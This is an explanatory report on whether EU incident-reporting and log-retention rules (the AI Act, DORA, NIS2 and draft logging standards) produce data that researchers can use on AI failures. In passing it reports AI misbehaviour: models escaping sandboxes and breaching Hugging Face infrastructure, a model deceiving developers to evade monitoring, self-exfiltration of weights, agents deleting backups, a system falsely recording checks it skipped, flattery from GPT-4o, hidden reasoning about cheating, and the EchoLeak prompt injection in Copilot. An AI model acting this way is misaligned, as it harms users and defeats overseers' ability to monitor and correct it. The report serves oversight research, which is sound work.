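# Do incident reporting and log retention rules generate usable data about AI failures?

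## What would make records of AI failures usable for research?

Incident reporting means notifying an authority or a shared database when a product or service fails in a way that harms people or could have harmed them. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have done it for decades. European law now requires, or soon will require, companies to report certain failures of AI systems to public authorities and to keep certain automatic records of how those systems ran. Researchers as well as regulators have an interest in these records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that systems in real use may fail in ways that tests before release cannot anticipate.

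### Reports and logs

A report is an account of an event that a person writes afterwards, while a log is a trace that a system generates automatically as it runs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example that helps show how their contents differ. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, looks up each customer's order history before answering their questions for a shop. The order database limits the number of requests it accepts, and when the agent exceeds that limit, it falls back on generic advice.

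Suppose a customer follows that advice and loses money. The shop's complaints department would record the date, the advice and the size of the loss. An engineer with the log would find the probable cause, the refused database request just before the answer, but not the loss, which happened later and somewhere else. Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

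### Three European laws and their vocabulary

According to the summary in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It requires companies to report the most serious failures and some systems to generate logs.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major ICT-related incidents, which are technology failures with a high adverse impact on a firm's critical or important functions.

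The NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, transport and health care. They must report significant incidents, meaning those that caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

DORA and NIS2 are not specific to AI, so DORA covers a payment system outage whether an AI model or a broken server caused it.

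An incident is generally an event in which an AI system's behaviour or malfunction led to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies, which matters when combining data from several sources. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and so do the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The AI Act does not define "incident", as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges. It defines only a "serious incident", as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

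The Act's other definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, determine who has which duties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

A high-risk AI system is one that the Act subjects to strict duties because of how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. The system's provider reports serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The most capable ones are classed as general-purpose models with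 systemic risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, includes the clause that requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the models.

### Warning, enforcement and learning

Regulators collect incident reports to get warning of danger, enforce the law and learn how failures happen. Data that work well for warning and enforcement can be nearly useless for learning.

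Research into why AI systems fail requires information that safety warnings and law enforcement do not. If a hospital reports that its system for sorting emergency patients by urgency rated a dying patient as low risk, the regulator can alert other hospitals the same day without knowing how often the system errs. To enforce the law, officials must establish who was responsible, what harm followed and which duty the company broke. A researcher who wants to know why such systems fail needs the cases in which a nurse caught the error in time, the data the system received about each patient, and the number of patients it rated correctly.

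The Commission's draft guidance contains a small example of the conflict. The Commission interprets the clause on fundamental rights narrowly so that authorities will not receive many reports of incidents that require no action from them. This is sensible for inspectors with limited time, but it also removes cases that researchers might have learned from.

Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report incidents. A reporting rule can still reduce harm by deterring careless practice, even if nobody analyses the reports. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim review, found that a duty to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumers'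 complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly through such deterrence.

### Seven tests of usable data

How much a researcher can do with a collection of incident records depends on seven properties: coverage, a consistent threshold, detail, a denominator, linkage, timeliness and access.

Coverage is the extent to which the records include the events that matter. These include near misses and misbehaviour that did no damage, such as an agent deleting files without permission when a backup happens to exist. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed almost all of them. Some laws cover more than major harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires a report when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring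 in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that one incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be.

Coverage also depends on who can report. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product, 81% took the problem to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency.

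Under a consistent threshold, two companies facing the same event would make the same decision about whether to report it. Loose wording can let companies avoid reporting. Kesari found that where American state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. The threshold also needs rules for counting incidents. If one faulty model gives the same bad answer to a thousand people, a company could file one report or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled question.

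Records need enough detail for investigators to find the causes of a failure. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as the web pages and tools the agent used) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). In a prompt injection, for example, someone might hide instructions in a web page that lead the agent to send out a user's private data. The description "the agent leaked data" would fit many causes, so to identify the right one an investigator needs the user's request, the text of the page, the agent's actions in order and, if it exists, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting).

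Even this is sometimes not enough. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. An outsider could not have discovered that from records of conversations.

To turn a count of incidents into a failure rate, researchers must divide it by a denominator, the amount the system was used. If system A has 40 incidents in 10 million decisions and system B has 10 in 1 million, A has more incidents but B fails two and a half times as often. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of a denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He writes that companies and regulators can largely avoid the problem for self-driving cars by counting miles, but that nobody knows how many individual decisions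 hiring software shapes, even though nearly all large American employers use it.

Even where counting is possible, someone must choose the unit for calculating a failure rate. A hospital could count every output of the AI system, every clinical decision in which a doctor responded to an output, or every patient visit during which the system was active. A single stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same harms can give a much lower rate per output than per visit.

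Linkage is the ability to tell that several records concern one event. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a disruption that a company has already reported under NIS2 can also be a serious incident under the AI Act, if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. One failure then produces two reports, possibly to two authorities. It may produce more, since a provider can submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. Without a shared identifier, a researcher may count the event several times. Matching reports also adds information about an event. In the American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to a further 7% that other sources had also submitted.

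Records are more useful when they are timely. A report may reach researchers after the provider has replaced the model, and a company may have deleted the logs by the time an investigator asks for them. But the earliest report tends to contain the least detail, because in the first days a company often knows what went wrong but not why.

Access means that people outside the company and the regulator can study the records, but it often conflicts with detail. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. Removing names does not fully protect privacy, because attackers can sometimes identify people from pseudonymised data. A regulator might therefore publish summaries and let approved researchers see the rest.

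### Which questions need which tests

Few research projects need all seven properties. A collection with no denominator may be excellent for one purpose and misleading for another.

| Research question | What the records need | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in one failure, and why? | Detail, linkage between report and log, access to both | Denominator, broad coverage |
| How many failures of a given type occurred? | Coverage, a consistent threshold, linkage to remove duplicates | Full logs of each event |
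| Is one system, or one year, worse than another? | Everything that counting needs, and a denominator | Full logs of each event |
| Is a new kind of failure appearing? | Timeliness, coverage of near misses | Denominator |

A single well-documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, however many similar cases went unreported. The investigator works backwards from the harm through the agent's actions, inputs and design, and needs evidence at each step.

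Counting is more demanding, because the events have to be comparable and the categories have to stay useful over time. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification by technology designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other", and revising it would break the comparison with earlier years.

Comparisons over time are harder still. The number of reports that an authority receives is the product of three quantities:

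*reports = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share of failures reported*

To measure a change in failure rate from incident reports, a researcher needs to know how much the system was used, and also needs either some reason to believe that the share of failures reported stayed the same or an estimate of how it changed. Suppose that in its first year a system makes 10 million decisions and fails 10 times per million, and that companies report half of the failures, so the authority receives 50 reports. In the second year the system makes 20 million decisions and fails 5 times per million, but companies report every failure, so the authority receives 100 reports. Reports have doubled although the system fails half as often. Dividing by the number of decisions gives 5 reports per million in both years, so the failure rate appears unchanged.

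Even a true failure rate would not show whether AI made things worse. Santoro makes this point about medicine, where patients sometimes come to harm whether doctors make decisions with AI or alone. To attribute a difference in harm to AI, a researcher needs a controlled comparison with unassisted care, and incident records cover only the cases that involved AI.

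## What must be reported under the EU AI Act, to whom and from when?

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The duty for models began in August 2025. The duty for high-risk systems formally began on 2 August 2026, but because of a July 2026 amendment, it probably will not apply to any systems until December 2027.

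### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a harm listed in the Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has broadly criticised many terms in the definition as undefined or vague. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 to clarify some of these terms.

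The Act required that guidance by 2 August 2025, and another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The final version had still not been published in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it seems not to have appeared by early December, so the Commission's interpretations are provisional.

The requirement of an incident or malfunction excludes very little. Under the European Commission's definition, a system malfunctions when any of its functions does not perform as intended, or when its performance falls below what the provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". A system that deceives its users would easily qualify.

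The causal link is harder to judge. Under the Commission's draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. The link can be indirect and run through a human decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient is harmed. To apply the test, the provider has to judge what the doctor would have done without the system, which it will rarely know. If the doctor would probably have made the same mistake, the system was not a cause and nobody has to report the harm.

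The Commission would also exclude incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, although misuse the provider could reasonably have foreseen still counts. Researchers could lose some of the most instructive cases as a result. Suppose a recruiter, without reading the applications, approves every rejection a hiring system proposes. The provider might call that a user's error, even though a researcher might see it as a predictable effect of automating the decision.

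Whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on the list of harms, and the Commission interprets some items more strictly than others. Serious harm to health is fairly broad and includes hospitalisation, serious psychological disease and treatment to prevent lasting injury. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, as when a failure destroys equipment that takes years to replace. Damage to property must make it unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price.

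An infringement of fundamental rights must interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, a condition that is not in the Act. This condition is also hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's examples of indirect harm, in which a scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. The system's error leads to the refusal, but a single refusal is not a large-scale infringement.

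Much of the misbehaviour that interests researchers therefore falls outside the definition. None of these events would be a serious incident:

- A hiring system records that it checked every applicant's references, although it skipped them. The employer finds out before deciding on anyone.
- A model under test escapes its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reaches the internet. Engineers shut it down before it touches anyone else's computers.
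- A triage system rates a patient with a heart attack as low risk. A nurse notices at once and overrules it.
- A fault in an AI system cuts power to a region for six hours without injuring anyone or damaging equipment. The disruption is serious but reversible.

The triage case would become reportable if the nurse noticed late and the patient needed surgery to prevent permanent damage, because the Commission counts such surgery as serious harm to health.

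The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls near misses and other potentially harmful events "AI hazards". The duty to report serious incidents does not cover them, but other parts of the AI Act cover some. Article 20(2) requires a provider to inform the authorities when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26(5) requires the same of a deployer that has reason to suspect such a risk. Both duties apply even if nobody has come to harm. The Commission's position is that companies must report a "widespread infringement" under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident. Without that limit, Article 73 might cover some hazards too, because the term includes unlawful conduct that is only likely to harm people in several countries.

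### How providers of high-risk systems report

Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days, counted from when it (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspected link is enough. The limit is two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

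These limits depend on when a company "becomes aware" of a serious incident, but the draft guidance does not define "becomes aware". This matters because an event is a serious incident only if an AI system helped to cause it. A lift manufacturer may learn that a lift has injured a passenger, and discover three months later that the lift's AI safety component was at fault. If the time limit starts only at that discovery, a company that never investigates may never have to report.

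Deployers often see the harm first. When a deployer identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) also requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, modified log files and overwritten training data. This gives investigators some protection against lost evidence, but the provider does not need the authorities' permission to make the changes.

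Article 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets no deadline for completing a report that a provider first sent incomplete. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission should therefore have records from all member countries, which no single national authority will have.

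### How providers of the most capable models report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, as quoted by act legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no limit in days. The Act also does not define a serious incident for these models, because the definition in Article 3(49) covers only AI systems.

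The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must still fulfil the duty in Article 55, but they do not have to follow the code's timetable.

Under Commitment 9 of the code, signatories look for serious incidents involving their models in sources such as news reports and incident databases. They also tell users and companies that build on the models how to report problems. A signatory that learns its model was involved in an incident has between 2 and 15 days to send an initial report. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

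| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Commitment 9 (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

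The code's cybersecurity category goes beyond the harms in Article 3(49). It covers cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model), and a model copying out its own weights. This makes the code better suited to AI agents, which can break into computers without injuring anyone or destroying property. The code still doesn't cover deception that leads to no breach or other harm.

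Companies and regulators have already had to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI notified the AI Office in 2026 after its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had alleged that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there, but the company said it could not confirm this. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, and noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

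It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company has not released, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised the possibility that European rules do not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the breach. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that by October lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers such incidents at all. If the exemption applies, developers may not have to report failures during internal tests, where they are likely to see dangerous behaviour first.

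### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

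Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113. But it creates duties only for providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider has to report under Article 73.

One could object that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and that legislators must have left Article 73 in force for a reason. They justified the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late, but a company doesn't need a technical standard to report a death.

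This objection largely fails because of Article 111(2). As amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their designs change significantly on or after that date. Any hiring system on sale in March 2027 will have reached the market before 2 December 2027, so it is exempt in March 2027 even if it counts as high-risk. On this reading, Article 73 covers no Annex III systems before December 2027 and no Annex I products before August 2028. The duties in Articles 20(2) and 26(5) are also postponed.

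Existing systems remain exempt after those dates. The law firm Orrick summarises the rule in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) as covering older systems only if companies substantially modify them. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and later units of the same design share it. If a provider launched a hiring system in 2025 and an employer buys the same version in 2029, the system's failures produce no Article 73 reports. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

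The first years of data will therefore come mostly from new and redesigned systems. The number of reports should rise as covered systems replace exempt ones, even if AI systems fail no more often than before. How fast this happens depends partly on whether regulators treat frequent software updates as significant changes in design.

The national side of the reporting system is also incomplete. In late July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) that had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act. Three more had notified theirs subject to final national decisions.

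Duties for providers of general-purpose models follow a separate timetable and have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date. As of December 2026, Article 55 is therefore probably the only part of the AI Act that can produce compulsory incident reports, and it applies to a small number of companies.

### Which high-risk reports go to the AI Office

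The Omnibus also changed who receives some Article 73 reports. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. When one of these systems is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office.

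A company that builds a hiring system on its own general-purpose model reports incidents to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar system on the same model reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. One flaw in the model could therefore lead to reports to several bodies. The model's developer might also have to report it under Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

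As exceptions, reports stay with national authorities if they concern Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, or certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider based in Ireland has a system that harms people in Spain, the information goes to Ireland. The new provision does not require the AI Office to send it to Spain, where officials would otherwise have received the original report, so a researcher who relied on Spanish records could miss the case. But the AI Office will hold reports on both the models and the systems of the largest developers, which should make the reports easier to match.

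### What other laws remove from the data

Article 73 also has two exceptions so that companies don't have to report the same failure twice. Article 73(9) requires providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices. Providers would therefore usually report the misread scan in the Commission's example to medical device regulators, even if the patient died.

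For critical infrastructure, the European Commission treats NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a law on protecting essential services, as equivalent. For credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, it treats DORA as equivalent if the company is a financial firm. A bank would report a breakdown of its scoring system under DORA, but it would report under the AI Act if the system's use of postcodes led it to systematically reject applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

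The exemption is arguably wider in the Commission's draft guidance than in the Act. Article 73(9) refers to *providers* that are subject to equivalent duties. An electricity company that buys software for managing its grid has duties under NIS2, but the software's provider may not. Under the Act's wording, that provider would still have to report every kind of serious incident. The draft guidance applies the exemption to AI systems for critical infrastructure as a group, so the provider would have to report only infringements of rights.

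Some events might then produce no incident report under either law. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An AI system that controls traffic signals could contribute to a fatal crash while the service keeps running and the data remain intact. It is unclear whether NIS2 would require a report, and Article 73 would not under the draft guidance. NIS2 is broader than Article 73 in another respect, because it also covers events that could have caused severe disruption but did not.

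Article 73 does not cover some products, including motor vehicles and aircraft, and the Omnibus added machinery to this group. The Commission must write requirements reflecting Article 73 into the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, so those rules should eventually produce reports on industrial robots.

The table assumes that all the postponed rules apply and that the Commission keeps its draft interpretation.

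| Failure | Report under Article 73? | Other reporting route |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects applicants at many employers because of their ethnicity | Yes | No equivalent sector law |
| An AI safety component in a lift seriously injures a passenger | Yes | Possibly lift safety rules |
| Diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies | No | Medical device rules |
| Grid software destroys a substation | No | NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive |
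| Grid software systematically cuts power to poorer districts | Yes, as a rights infringement | Possibly NIS2 |
| A bank's credit scoring system corrupts its customers' records | No | DORA, if the incident is major |

The remaining reports will probably be mainly about large-scale infringements of rights in fields such as hiring, education, policing and migration. They will cover physical harm for a few products, such as lifts and toys. To study most medical, financial and infrastructure failures, researchers will need records that other authorities collect under other laws. The DORA and NIS2 records also include ordinary outages and cyberattacks, so researchers will first have to find the AI cases among them.

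## What do the required logs record, and could an investigator reconstruct a failure from them?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to generate logs, but for most of them it does not list what the logs must contain. An investigator with only the legally required minimum could probably learn that something unusual happened in the past six months, but often not why.

### What Article 12 requires

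Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logging must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Like most duties for high-risk systems, this one applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

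The provider must decide which events serve these purposes. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and advises companies to base the decision on their own risk assessments. Two makers of similar hiring tools could therefore keep very different logs and both argue that they comply. One might store every application, score and model version, while the other stores error messages and weekly rejection rates. A log designed around known risks may also miss unforeseen failures, which researchers have the most reason to study.

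Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Even this list covers only the faces that matched, so a researcher could look for people the system wrongly identified but not for wanted people it missed. The log would let the researcher calculate the rate of false matches per hour of use, but not necessarily per face compared.

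### How long companies must keep the logs

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a hiring tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the scores while the employer holds the record of who got an interview, and an investigator would need both. *Right to History* (2026) points out that no provider controls the log when an agent runs on someone's personal hardware. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private user has no duty to keep the log either.

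Other European or national laws, particularly on data protection, can also override the six-month minimum. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than necessary. The aai-institute guide advises companies to follow whichever law sets the longer period, but Article 19 does not contain that rule, and data protection law could sometimes require earlier deletion.

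The six-month minimum probably protects logs for that period because, as datenschutz-notizen argues, companies can cite it to justify keeping personal data that long. To keep logs longer, a company has to show that the system's purpose requires it. A cautious lawyer may advise deleting everything as soon as the six months end.

### What the logging standards add

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should log events, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that connects such logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division of labour as deliberate, with the European standard building on the international one.

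The international draft is far more specific than the Act. The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) names events that should trigger a log entry, including user requests and their results, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of bias and changes in the model's performance over time. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, logs must also capture failed operations, retries and fallbacks. In the customer service example, such a log would show the shop's agent being refused a database request and switching to generic advice.

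However, VDE notes that the draft does not impose a fixed schema. The draft's annex offers only a sample data structure that companies can adapt. Two companies could log the same information under different names and in different units, and a researcher would have to reconcile the logs before comparing them.

A more basic limitation of the European draft is its narrow definition of traceability. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring tool can pass both checks and still discriminate. Logs that meet this definition would help an inspector establish compliance, but a researcher looking for causes may need more.

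The same draft would require providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until people could identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so the requirement could extend retention well beyond six months for systems used in hiring or border control.

Neither standard gives companies legal certainty yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft. DIN's undated project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a 2026 edition whose European version is still a final draft. The European standard reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. National standards bodies comment on the text at this stage. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply.

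The standard might be published with known flaws. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. Even after a standard is published, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act only once the European Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

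### What banks and digital companies already log

The logging rules under DORA and NIS2 already apply, but they concern the security and operation of computer systems. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets technical rules for DORA, requires financial firms to log system access, system changes, capacity, operations and network traffic. Firms set their own retention periods based on their risks. They must keep all evidence about an incident, but for no longer than necessary.

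The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, issued under NIS2, lists twelve types of log, such as network traffic, logins, changes to backup files and the activities of administrator accounts. Companies must record these "where appropriate" and keep them for a "predefined period" of their own choosing. The regulation covers digital businesses such as search engines and social networks. Hospitals and power companies follow national rules instead.

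Neither regulation mentions a model's inputs, outputs or reasoning. A bank could log them under DORA's broad category of "ICT operations", but it does not have to. If a fraud detection model wrongly blocks thousands of customers' cards, the required logs may show only healthy servers and normal traffic.

The logs would be more useful for investigating an AI agent that damages other systems. If an agent deletes a company's backups, a NIS2 log should record the deletion, the account and the time. If the company is a bank, DORA's records of system changes might show that it had updated the model the day before. Both regulations also require companies to synchronise their clocks, which makes it easier to put events from several systems in order. But the log would not contain the instruction that led to the deletion, and if the agent used an employee's account, the log might record its actions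 as the employee's.

### What an investigator of an AI agent needs

Ezell and colleagues worked out which records would help explain an agent's failure. They adapted methods from the study of human error, which trace an accident from an organisation's decisions to a person's last mistake. They matched each possible cause with the information needed to test it. The table combines their list with other records an investigator would want. Its last column gives the closest items in the draft international standard, based on DIN's contents list and VDE's summary.

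| Record | What an investigator could learn from it | Closest item in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the web pages or files the agent read | Whether an instruction was unclear or malicious | User requests |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update caused the failure, and which version to run again | Component identifiers |
| Tool calls and the tools' responses | What the agent did, and whether a tool failed first | Failed operations, retries and fallbacks |
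| Outputs | What the user or another system received | Results of user requests |
| Written reasoning, where the company keeps it | Which plan or misunderstanding came before the action | None listed |
| Permissions and approvals | Who allowed the agent to act | User IDs, where privacy permits |
| Human interventions | Whether anyone checked, corrected or stopped the agent | Interventions by users or operators |

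A model's written reasoning can help an investigator identify any of the three types of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish, but it is not fully reliable. They cite evidence that it does not always match how the model reached its answer, and that models penalised in training for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide it. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the agent's actions.

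Some evidence lies outside the agent. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after its use. An investigator may also need to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version, settings and surrounding code.

The framework's example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A prompt injection in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could identify likely causes from public information, but could not determine which was responsible. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, and each cause would require a different fix.

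The case doesn't show that investigators with full logs would find the right cause, because nobody has tested the framework that way. Sidhu and colleagues say the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. They mention one attempt, by Mylius in 2024, to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Fuller logs would at least let investigators check such inferences.

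Failures are harder to reconstruct when several agents work together. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log then captures the complete decision, because each agent holds part of the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that organisations have no shared way to assemble evidence from a process that involves more than one of them. If a company's purchasing agent accepts a bad offer from a supplier's sales agent, an investigator may need two logs with different formats and deletion dates to explain why.

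### Recording what people did

Even a complete log of the AI system may not explain a decision that people and software made together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible, weak supervision or failed attempts to correct a mistake. It calls the lack of this information in ordinary logs the "interaction-trace gap".

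The paper proposes a minimum set of extra records that would show when authority passed between a person and the system, whether the system's actual role matched its declared one, when somebody checked its work, how people tried to repair errors, and who owned the final decision. For example, a company might describe its hiring tool as advisory while its recruiters approve 500 recommendations in a row within seconds. The model's inputs and outputs would look the same whether or not the recruiters read the applications, but the proposed records would show that the tool was making the decisions.

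The paper compares its proposal with other schemes for governing agents and applies it to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. These examples illustrate the gap, but they can't show how often it prevents an investigator from finding a cause, or whether companies could collect the records at a reasonable cost.

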